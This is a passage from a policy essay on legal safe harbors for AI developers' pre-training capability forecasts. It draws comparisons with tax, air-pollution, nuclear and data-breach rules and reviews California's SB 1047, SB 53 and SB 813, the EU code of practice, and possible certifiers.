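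This is the closest match to a safe harbor for AI forecasts. The company makes the estimate itself, knows more than the government, and gains from errors in its favor. The law waives the penalty for a reasonable error but still corrects the error, as the proposed safe harbor would.

The main difference is that a later correction can repair a tax error more fully than a forecasting error. The IRS can collect unpaid tax with interest years later, which leaves the public roughly where it would have been. If a thief copies a model's weights during three months of weak security, no duty imposed later can undo the theft. However, an AI regulator would find it easier to prove the error, because a finished model gets a definite score on a named test, whereas an arm's-length price is itself an estimate that the two sides can dispute.

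The tax rule requires ten "principal documents", and several of its requirements would suit an AI procedure. The company must describe the methods it rejected and explain why it rejected them. It must keep relevant data that it obtained after the tax year ended but before it filed, even if the data count against it. If similar transactions between unrelated companies give a range of prices, choosing one at the extreme without good reason counts against the company. The hypothetical developer that fitted three curves and filed only the lowest forecast would have failed this test.

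A company can use an unlisted method if it reasonably concludes that none of the listed ones is likely to be reliable. It can also ask the IRS for an agreement approving a method in advance. Tax Controversy 360's *IRS roundup* (2026) reports 178 applications for such agreements in 2025 and 110 completed ones. Approval for an earlier year still helps a company if its circumstances haven't materially changed or it adjusts the method to reflect the changes.

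The IRS wrote *Effectiveness of Internal Revenue Code Section 6662(e)* (2001) in response to a Senate committee that asked whether the section was working. In an anonymous survey of 696 companies, 82% said they had documented at least 5% of their internal transactions by value, and 48% said they had documented nearly all of them. But only 46% of the companies that received the survey gave usable answers, and nobody could check the answers, so the true figures may well be lower.

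IRS experts also read the files of 25 large companies. They rated 4 excellent, 6 good, 9 moderate and 6 poor. A few files had every required document but seemed written to support a price or income figure rather than to find the right one. A certifier that only checked that the documents were there would have missed this.

According to the study's *Appendix*, Company 5 finished its documents for 1995 to 1997 in December 1997, too late for the first two years. The documents did not mention that its pricing methods conflicted with those it had agreed to in earlier audits. Another company in the study submitted a single 1995 analysis for 1996, 1997 and 1998 without updating it for changes in its business. An AI developer could similarly reuse last year's small runs without updating them.

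The requirement also did some good. Company 7 received its analysis from an accounting firm before filing, and in some cases changed the income it reported as a result. Almost all the examiners said the documents saved them time. However, the IRS was evaluating a system it ran and reviewed only companies that had prepared documents, so the study cannot show how much the rule improved prices overall.

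For a long time, companies with poor transfer pricing documentation ran little risk of a penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Transfer Pricing and §6662 Penalties* (2023) reports that the IRS's advisory council noted in 2018 that the agency had not consistently demanded the penalty, even though some documentation may have fallen short. The IRS has since become much stricter. In 2024, Airbnb went to court over an IRS claim for $1.33 billion in tax and $573 million in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Transfer Pricing Enforcement Trend Calls for Self-Assessment* (2024). By 2026, The Tax Adviser reported that examiners in many cases routinely sought penalties even from companies that had kept documents.

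The change in enforcement was possible because so much depends on the word "reasonably". AI developers would face the same uncertainty if their protection depended on what a regulator considered reasonable.

### Air pollution models

Anyone who wants to build a large factory or power plant in a part of the US with clean air must first predict how much pollution it will add. The applicant uses a dispersion model, a computer program that calculates how emissions will spread, given the weather and terrain. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to specify which models to use. The agency published its first list in April 1978, according to *40 CFR Appendix W to Part 51*.

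The list is part of federal regulations, so EPA has to propose each change publicly, consider comments and publish a final rule. It has no fixed schedule and makes changes when it sees a need. EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2003) made CALPUFF the preferred model for pollution that travels long distances. Two and a half years later, EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005) replaced the general-purpose model, ISC3, with AERMOD.

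The next major revision, EPA's *Revisions to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (January 2017), improved AERMOD and removed several models, including CALPUFF, from the preferred list. The government then delayed its effective date until May. EPA proposed more improvements in October 2023, in *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System*, and issued the final rule 13 months later, in 2024. Those 13 months don't include the scientific work on the new version, which had to come first.

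Applicants do not always have to wait for EPA to update its list of preferred models, because EPA also keeps a list of alternatives that the authority reviewing a permit can approve case by case. One way to justify an alternative is to show that it predicts measured pollution better than the preferred model does. A similar comparison would be a good test for AI forecasting procedures.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also recommends a modeling protocol, a written plan that the applicant discusses with the authority before running the model. Like a forecast filed before training, the protocol makes it harder to choose methods after seeing the results.

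If the air later turns out dirtier than the model predicted, a plant that has kept to its permitted emissions has generally not broken its permit, though the state may have to tighten its rules. An equivalent AI law would be far too generous, because it would let a developer keep using ordinary security after its AI system proved more capable than forecast.

### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

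A nuclear reactor needs emergency cooling in case a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Nobody can test this by breaking the largest pipe of a working reactor, so the operator has to calculate what would happen. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets several limits on the result, including a maximum calculated temperature of 2,200 °F for the metal tubes around the fuel.

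The operator must use a model that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts. It can use a realistic model, but must compare it with experiments and estimate its uncertainty. Or it can use a conservative model with the features prescribed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*. For instance, the conservative model must assume that the reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power or more, to allow for instrument error.

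An AI procedure could offer the same choice. Developers with a good forecasting record could use their own measured uncertainty, while others would have to add a fixed, pessimistic allowance, especially for post-training.

The rule defines a model broadly, to include the computer programs, the assumptions, the parameter values and the way the operator handles inputs and outputs. An operator who changes a parameter value therefore can't claim to be using the same model. The definition for a capability forecast should similarly include the data mixture, tuning and elicitation.

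The NRC's most useful idea for AI is its system for reporting errors. At least once a year, operators must report every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the effect is more than 50 °F, they have 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller errors count towards the same limit regardless of direction, so one that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F add up to 60 °F. This is sensible because a model with two such errors is unreliable even if its answer is right.

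A report from the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models*, is an example of how the rule applies. The operator had learned of an error in how the model treated heat radiating from the fuel tubes. Because earlier errors and changes had added up to more than 50 °F, the operator had to report the new error within 30 days.

An operator that reports an error in its calculation must still meet the safety limits. If the corrected calculation shows that the reactor would violate one, the operator must propose immediate steps to fix the problem, and the NRC can restrict the reactor's operation.

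The NRC can require a report on a faulty calculation within a month, but the limits that the calculation has to meet change much more slowly. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits to reflect recent research. More than twelve years later, in July 2026, the old limits were still in the rule, which the NRC had last amended in 2007.

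### Data breaches in Ohio

Ohio's data-protection law, which took effect in November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defense against claims that their poor security led to a data breach. To use the defense, a company must have had a written security program and complied with it. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the program must reasonably conform to one of several named standards, such as the cybersecurity framework of NIST, a federal standards agency, or the ISO 27000 series of international standards.

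Nobody certifies the company beforehand, so it has to prove its compliance in court. The law's requirements depend on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of better tools. The law covers only tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm, so a similar AI law would not protect a developer from a regulator's fine.

In Ohio, when NIST or another body publishes a final revision of a standard, companies that use the standard have one year to conform to the revision. Legislators do not have to update the technical requirements, but outside bodies gain considerable influence over who gets legal protection.

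The deadline has an exception for companies that use a combination of standards. If two or more of those standards change, the company has until one year after the latest revision to adopt them all. For example, if one standard changes in January 2027 and another in November 2027, the company has until November 2028 to adopt both, which gives it 22 months for the first. If standards changed every few months, as they might in AI, a company could argue that the deadline never arrives.

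### Which method of revision could keep up with AI

| Regime | Who approves the method | Required record | After a wrong prediction or other failure | How the method changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company forecasts (Rule 175) | Nobody | No fixed list, but the forecast needs a reasonable basis | The investor must show bad faith or the lack of a reasonable basis | With ideas of what is reasonable |
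| Prices inside companies | The tax regulations list methods, and the IRS can approve one for a single company | Ten principal documents, nearly all ready at filing | The company owes the tax but no penalty | New regulations, or an unlisted method with reasons |
| Air pollution permits | EPA, or the reviewing authority for alternatives | A modeling protocol and the analysis | The plant generally keeps its permit | Public rulemaking, or case-by-case approval |
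| Reactor cooling | The NRC | A full description of the model, and reports of errors | The operator recalculates and, if necessary, fixes the plant | Error reports within 30 days or a year, but rulemaking for the limits |
| Data breaches in Ohio | Outside bodies write the standards, but nobody certifies the company | A written security program | The claim fails if the company proves compliance | Outside revision, with a year to adopt it |

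Public rulemaking is too slow for the technical details of an AI procedure. A regulator that began a 13-month revision in August 2025 to add OpenAI's capture-the-flag test would have finished in September 2026, after OpenAI had retired the test. Rulemaking still suits matters that change slowly, such as who must file a forecast, what the logs must contain and how a developer loses its protection.

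Ohio's approach could be faster, but only if the outside body works quickly and the law drops the one-year grace period. With that grace period, a developer could lawfully be two versions behind if a new version came out every six months. A better deadline would be tied to the training run, so that every forecast filed after a revision had to use the new version.

Applying a revised method immediately could be harsh on a developer that had just finished its small runs, which might use 15% or more of the main run's compute. If the revision only improves accuracy, the developer could have, say, 60 days to file under the old version. If the certifier finds that the old version forecasts too low, there should be no grace period.

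Letting developers use unlisted methods, as the tax and air pollution rules do, is the quickest way to bring in new techniques. The tax rule lets a company choose its method and defend the choice later, but an AI forecast determines which safety duties apply from the first day of training, so the certifier would have to approve the method before the run. The certifier could ask the developer to backtest the new method and a listed method on the same past runs, and accept the new one only if it does better. With so few frontier runs to compare, the result would often be inconclusive. The developer might then choose whichever method gave the lower forecast, so the certifier should refuse any change that the developer cannot justify with evidence.

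The reactor rule handles errors best because it adds up their sizes even when they cancel out. Suppose an AI certifier sets the limit for prompt reporting at 3 points on the threshold test. A developer finds that its test software marked some correct answers as wrong, which lowered the forecast by 2 points, and that a bad curve fit raised it by 2 points. The forecast is unchanged, but the errors add up to 4 points, so the developer has to report them promptly. The certifier can then warn other developers that use the same software.

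A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a reactor that runs for decades, but it would be a quarter of a four-month training run. Recalculating a forecast from existing scores takes hours, so the deadline for AI developers could be a few days.

The most workable arrangement combines several of these methods. Lawmakers would set the duties and penalties, and the certifier would publish the approved tests, curves and allowances in a separate annex that it could change after a short public comment period. It would also issue error notices that take effect immediately. Such fast changes would leave developers and outside critics little time to point out mistakes, but the certifier could partly make up for this by reviewing each urgent change again after three months.

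### Forecasts filed under a withdrawn version

Suppose a developer files a forecast in January under version 3 of the procedure and starts training in February. In March, the certifier withdraws version 3 because new evidence shows that it underestimates the effect of post-training. The developer complied with the law in January, but the forecast is no longer credible.

The tax rule suggests treating penalties separately from corrections. If approval of a forecasting method is withdrawn, a developer that used the method should stay protected from penalties for the period before the withdrawal, since approval would otherwise offer little protection. But the developer should have to recalculate its forecast within a few days, and the new forecast should determine which duties apply from then on.

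In the earlier invented case, the forecast was 38%, with an interval from 30% to 46%, and extra duties began at 50%. If version 3 left out 8 points of improvement from post-training, the corrected forecast is 46%, with an interval from 38% to 54%. Under a cautious procedure that uses the upper end of the interval, the duties now apply. If the finished model scores 55%, the developer pays no fine for the January forecast, only for any breach of the duties after the recalculation deadline.

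Withdrawing an approved forecasting method should have less effect when the new version is only more precise. If the certifier replaces one curve with another that has a slightly smaller average error, there is little reason to disturb a training run already under way. When EPA replaced the air quality model ISC3 with AERMOD, it similarly let permitting authorities approve plans based on the old model for a year.

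A developer that has filed a forecast but not started training has a weaker claim to keep relying on the old version. If old filings stayed valid indefinitely, developers that expected a stricter version could file forecasts for every run they might want before it took effect. The law should therefore make a forecast expire if training does not start within, say, 60 days, and immediately if the certifier withdraws the version because its forecasts are too low. It should also prevent developers from reusing an old forecast for a new run, much as the company with the 1995 pricing study tried to reuse that study for later tax years.

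A developer may also prefer a newer version of the procedure to the one it used. When the current tax penalty rules took effect in February 1996, companies could choose to apply them to earlier tax years that were still open, back to 1994. Giving AI developers that choice after any results were in would be dangerous, because a developer whose forecast was wrong could pick whichever version excused it. Switching versions would be safe before training starts, when nobody knows the result.

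A developer that knew about the flaw first should lose its protection from the start. For example, the exclusion for knowledge should apply if its engineers had written in January that version 3 missed most of the gain from post-training.

The certifier might also hesitate to withdraw a faulty version if that meant stopping several expensive runs at once. Requiring developers only to recalculate their forecasts makes the decision easier, since those whose corrected forecasts are still well below the threshold could continue. The runs that had to pause would be those that the faulty version had wrongly allowed to proceed under ordinary security.

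## Safe harbors and forecasting duties in AI law, and who would certify

Lawmakers have tried most parts of a forecasting safe harbor, but never together. A 2024 California bill would have excused a developer's honest mistakes in predictions about its own model, but a committee removed the prediction from the bill. The EU asks developers for forecasts, but few consequences follow from what they predict. In September 2026, California passed a law under which the state will designate private AI auditors, but an audit gives a developer hardly any protection in court.

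### SB 1047 and the good-faith error

The first versions of SB 1047 required a developer to decide, before training a large model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made this step optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". An exempt developer did not have to meet the bill's main duties, such as protecting the model's weights against sophisticated attackers and being able to shut the model down.

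One way for a developer to qualify for the exemption was to predict that its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capability, and would have no greater general capability. The developer made this forecast before training the model, and the forecast determined which duties applied. The developer had to take account of official guidance and industry best practice, but the bill prescribed no forecasting method.

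The bill also counted hazardous capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. Developers would therefore have had to predict the effects of post-training, where the experimental evidence is weakest.

The clause on "a good faith error", outlined earlier, treated a developer as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped. This was in effect a safe harbor for wrong forecasts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains why an honest mistake would probably not have been perjury.

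One gap in the drafting was that the clause deemed the developer compliant with the subdivision on exemptions, but the skipped duties were in the next subdivision. A prosecutor could have argued that the developer was still liable for training the model without meeting them. The more natural reading is that an exempt developer did not owe those duties until it found the error, but a court would have had to settle the point.

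The 30 days also ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error. A developer that found its mistake six weeks after training ended would have missed the deadline, even if it had acted honestly. A developer whose checkpoint test contradicted its forecast in March, meanwhile, had no express duty to report this before training ended in July. By then it could hardly have claimed that the error was in good faith, but the clause did not expressly rule out that claim.

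Most importantly, the clause didn't require any particular records or effort, so a developer that guessed sincerely would have had the same protection as one that trained five small models and fitted three curves.

By June, the California Legislature had relaxed the test for the exemption. The developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, rather than reasonably exclude the possibility of one. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The good-faith clause did not change.

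The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* then proposed amendments that removed the exemption and required third-party audits from 2028, and described the changes as clarifying and strengthening the bill. Without the exemption, developers owed the full duties for every covered model, so their duties no longer depended on a forecast that might be wrong and need excusing. But this put a heavier burden on developers of harmless models above the compute threshold.

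### SB 53 and reasonable statements

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and prohibits false or misleading statements about those risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment that exempted statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

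Suppose a developer announces that its next model will not be able to give serious help with cyberattacks, but the finished model can. To rely on the exception, the developer must have believed the announcement and had reasonable grounds for it. This standard is stricter than SB 1047's, which required only sincerity, and similar to the one in the SEC's Rule 175 on company forecasts. A record of small training runs and the curves fitted to them would be good evidence of reasonable grounds.

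But SB 53 doesn't require a forecast for each training run. A cautious company can say nothing, or make a forecast as vague as OpenAI's "in the near future".

The penalty is also too small to make developers forecast better. Under a $1 million fine, the $1 million check from the earlier example would save the developer only $50,000.

### SB 813, from a full defense to a piece of evidence

In March 2025, an amendment replaced the whole text of California's SB 813 with a plan for private certification of AI, according to CalMatters' collection of the bill's versions, *SB 813* (2026). The state's Attorney General would designate certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Anyone sued for injury or property damage caused by a certified model would have an affirmative defense, unless they had acted with intent.

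The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the objections at length. In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee expected certified developers to lose their economic incentive to look for new risks, which would lead to a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Companies using the software might also avoid looking for risks, because it is hard to prove that someone intended a harm they knew nothing about.

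This is the same problem as with the unlisted $1 million check. The committee said SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard of care for developers, whereas SB 813 would have set a maximum.

The committee also worried about the certifiers. They would compete for clients and could attract them by lowering their standards. Each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan. The harshest penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

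The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, argued that the defense was unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company followed sensible standards. They also argued that it would be harmful if the standards were poor, because following poor standards should not excuse a company.

In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. The presumption covered only developers, and admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption" could overcome it.

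Read literally, this was a weak presumption. A plaintiff might have rebutted it with an engineer's email warning of the danger, without first proving that the developer was careless. A stronger version would have required that proof. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether certification is worth the cost, and the bill could have been clearer about it.

By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the change, and its section on costs still describes the old presumption, in text apparently copied from the year before. The most likely explanation is that several opponents had demanded the removal of any liability shield. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the framework lacked clear incentives. The complaint was reasonable, because a developer would have had little reason other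 than its reputation to pay for an audit.

The final wording on lawsuits came in July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among amendments made in response to feedback from interested groups, but doesn't name the group that asked for it.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
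| May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Nothing stated |
| July 2026 and the signed law | Is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" |

Two changes made in the last weeks before signing affect whether audits become box-ticking. The 24 August text defined an audit as an assessment of whether a model met minimum requirements, such as for safety and security. The signed law defines it as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems, so an auditor can complete one without testing the model. The August text also required auditors to have no financial dependence on the company they assessed. The signed law drops the word "financial" and lets the company pay auditors market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

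Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

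The clause on lawsuits offers the weakest of the four levels of protection, so developers may gain almost nothing from it. It can also hurt them, since a plaintiff can use an audit that found faults. The clause applies to claims that an AI system caused harm, so it would not obviously help a developer fined for an inaccurate forecast that harmed nobody.

It is also unclear which audits qualify. The clause covers audits performed under "a standard identified under this chapter", but the Legislature removed the commission that was supposed to write the standards. Working groups will now help the agency identify existing standards.

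Recommendations under Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 are due in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will fill any of these gaps.

### Europe's forecasting duty

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest forecasting duty now in use. Under Measure 1.1 of its safety and security chapter, a developer that signs the code must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier its models have reached, justify the estimate and explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. For example, a developer whose best model is in the second of four cyber tiers might estimate a 50% chance of reaching the third within nine months.

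These estimates have much less legal weight than the forecasts in a safe harbor would. They describe the company's future models in general, not a particular training run, and a low estimate does not by itself release the developer from any duty. The developer therefore has little reason to bias the estimate downward or to spend millions making it accurate.

The code allows developers to take account of forecasts made jointly with other companies. At a March 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, signatories asked how these forecasts would affect compliance. The European Commission does not appear to have published a decision by early October. If it decided that any estimate based on a joint forecast was automatically justified, it would in effect be approving a forecasting procedure.

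Developers that forecast jointly can gather enough data for a backtest sooner. One developer may need years to complete the nine comparable runs that a simple backtest requires, while three that pool their results might need a third of the time. But they could all make the same mistake, and a developer with private evidence of a faster rise could rely on the group's lower forecast without disclosing that evidence. A safe harbor could sensibly require each developer to file its own estimate as well and explain any difference from the group's. A neutral body could combine the estimates so that competitors do not see one another's plans.

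Following the code brings a limited legal benefit. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until European harmonized standards exist. Only those standards create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

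A signatory with a badly wrong but well-justified estimate could therefore argue that it had followed the code, and could ask for a lower fine if the Commission disagreed. This offers some protection, but the developer cannot calculate in advance how much. The Commission also promised signatories a more lenient first year, until August 2026, in which it would treat those that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. That promise did not cover wrong predictions.

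### A tolerance for errors in compute

The EU already accepts a numerical margin of error for training compute, which developers have to estimate before training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two main approaches, one based on hardware and the other on the model's design.

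The hardware approach multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For 4,000 chips running for 60 days at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, this gives about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The design-based approach uses the earlier approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

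Both estimates are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but if the first were 30% too low, the true figure would exceed it, at about 1.08 × 10²⁵. The margin allows for error in the estimate and does not change the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP or will pass it. Much like the proposed safe harbor, this arrangement tolerates a reasonable error, but the duty begins once the developer learns of it.

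The 30% tolerance for compute would not work for capability forecasts. In the invented case, a 30% error in compute would change the forecast by 0.8 points, but the forecast was off by 17. Developers can calculate compute by multiplying known quantities, but nobody has a comparable formula for skill at cyberattacks. A tolerance for capability forecasts would have to be set in points on a named test, based on past forecasting errors.

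### The argument over licensed private bodies

SB 813 drew on a wider debate about who should oversee AI developers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the outcomes these companies must achieve, such as an acceptable level of risk. Developers would have to buy regulatory services from one of the companies, and the companies would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

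Dean Ball's private-governance proposal would give immunity to developers who choose to participate. Both proposals assume that governments lack the technical staff to write detailed AI rules and move too slowly to keep them current. A private body can pay higher salaries, change its methods without a public rulemaking, and specialize in one kind of risk.

This case is strong for forecasting. A certifier would have to know how to detect a badly tuned small run or a suspicious data mixture, and few civil servants have ever trained a large model. The certifier might also need to change its post-training allowance several times a year.

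The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, objects that developers would be hiring the certifiers who judge them. A developer that wants a low forecast would look for the certifier with the smallest post-training allowance, and certifiers know this. The record of privacy seals and certified children's apps supports the objection. The objection is weaker against Hadfield and Clark's version than against a simple market for certificates, because their private regulators would have to meet outcomes that the government sets. But catastrophes are so rare that a lax private regulator could look successful for years.

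The threat of losing its license may not be enough to deter a certifier. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one certifier might serve two of the three largest. Revoking its license could end both companies' protection in the middle of a training run, and a government that wanted to avoid the disruption would be tempted to give the certifier another chance. A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out another weakness in the first version of SB 813, which would have let a developer keep its defense while the Attorney General was removing its certifier.

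LawAI's alternative is insurance. Insurers also depend on developers for their income, but an insurer that accepts a lax forecast has to pay for losses if the forecast is wrong. If an insurer covers $50 million of losses from a forecast miss, the extra $1 million check would save it $2.5 million in expected payments. The insurer can therefore offer a discount larger than the cost of the check, even though no approved procedure lists that check. It also has a reason to look for other checks, unlike a certifier paid a flat fee.

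Many legal systems restrict insurance against government fines, so insurance would suit lawsuits over harm better than penalties for an incorrect forecast. An insurer's liability stops at the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to prevent catastrophic losses above that limit. Insurers would also have very few past frontier training runs from which to calculate premiums. Insurance can give developers an incentive to reduce risk only if they remain liable for something, so it would not work alongside full immunity.

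### Four possible certifiers

Certifying can mean approving a forecasting procedure or confirming that a developer followed it. The candidate certifiers differ in how well they suit each job.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest access because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself. Developers do not choose or pay the officials who do this. But the office is slow. Drafting the code of practice took more than nine months, even though it covered only general commitments, without approved curves or numerical allowances. The office also has to compete with AI companies for technical staff.

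CAISI, the US testing center, has the most relevant experience of any American agency because it evaluates frontier models. It can publish technical guidance without a full rulemaking. But it has relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose priorities can change with the administration. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs, review their audit results, and suspend or revoke licenses. It would also require large developers to hire a licensed IVO for checks twice a year.

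Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bring together large numbers of experts. The California Chamber of Commerce cited this in opposing SB 813's planned seven-member commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The Chamber also said that such bodies work "over many years" to reach consensus. That pace would suit a standard format for training logs, but a capability test can go out of use in months. Companies also send many of the experts, and standards bodies do not normally inspect anyone's confidential records.

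Private IVOs should be the fastest certifiers, but it is doubtful that enough competent ones exist. In a letter on a related bill, the Chamber, TechNet and two other industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They were arguing against a regulation they disliked, but AI auditing does lack agreed standards.

Access is another problem for IVOs in California. The signed SB 813 gives them no right to see a developer's records, so they will see only what their contract allows. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year and give them all the materials they reasonably need.

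| Certifier | Skill | Independence from developers | Access to records | Speed | Answerable for a bad procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Growing, but short of specialists | High | Strong legal powers | Slow | To EU courts and politicians |
| CAISI | High for testing, less proven for forecasts | High, but exposed to politics | Mostly voluntary so far | Fairly fast | To Congress and the administration |
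| Standards bodies | Broad | Mixed, since companies take part | Little | Slow | Hardly at all |
| Private IVOs | Potentially high, still unproven | Low if developers choose and pay them | Whatever the contract or law allows | Fast | Through loss of designation |

The last column is the least satisfactory for all four. Suppose an approved procedure leaves out most of the gain from post-training, and three developers train dangerous models under ordinary security because of it. The developers are protected, and it would be difficult to sue a government agency for a poor technical judgment. Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for removing an IVO must consider factors such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. The list omits methods that turn out to be wrong, although doubts about an IVO's competence might cover them. The 2025 version was tougher because it let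 the Attorney General revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm.

Having different bodies approve the procedure and check compliance would avoid the worst conflicts of interest. A public body with no clients, such as CAISI or the AI Office, could approve the procedure and publish how well its forecasts had performed. IVOs could check the logs and repeat some of the small runs. The public body would assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a fund that all developers contributed to, so no IVO could win business by being lenient. Anthropic, itself a developer, has suggested government or pooled funding for independent evaluators, according to the same committee analysis.

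The public body might still approve a weak procedure under political pressure, but publishing the backtests would at least make that visible. State assignment would also remove the competition that Ball, Hadfield and Clark expect to improve methods, though an IVO could propose a better procedure and show that it predicted past runs more accurately.

### Duties to review

Neither California nor the EU has set a review schedule frequent enough to keep a forecasting procedure current. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code advised reviewing it about every two years. A developer that started a frontier training run every six months could complete four between reviews.

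California's June 2026 draft required the planned commission to review its standards at least once a year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of documents. The concern was reasonable, but "regularly" sets no enforceable deadline. The commission could have had an annual deadline for the documents that name tests and numbers, and reviewed the rest less often.

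The duty that remains in the signed law applies mainly to the criteria for choosing auditors, which can change slowly without much harm. IVOs can update their own methods at any time, and each must send the state a yearly report summarizing them. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, which could be 2029 if the agency takes until the 2028 deadline to write its criteria.

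A more useful provision in the 2025 version of SB 813 let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation when new technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete, without waiting for the three-year designation to expire. A forecasting law could use a more precise trigger and require a review whenever two of the last ten forecasts under a procedure had missed on the low side. If each forecast had a 5% chance of such a miss and the misses were independent, chance alone would trigger a review about 9% of the time. The procedure should therefore stay in force during the review until the certifier finds a fault, unless the misses are large.
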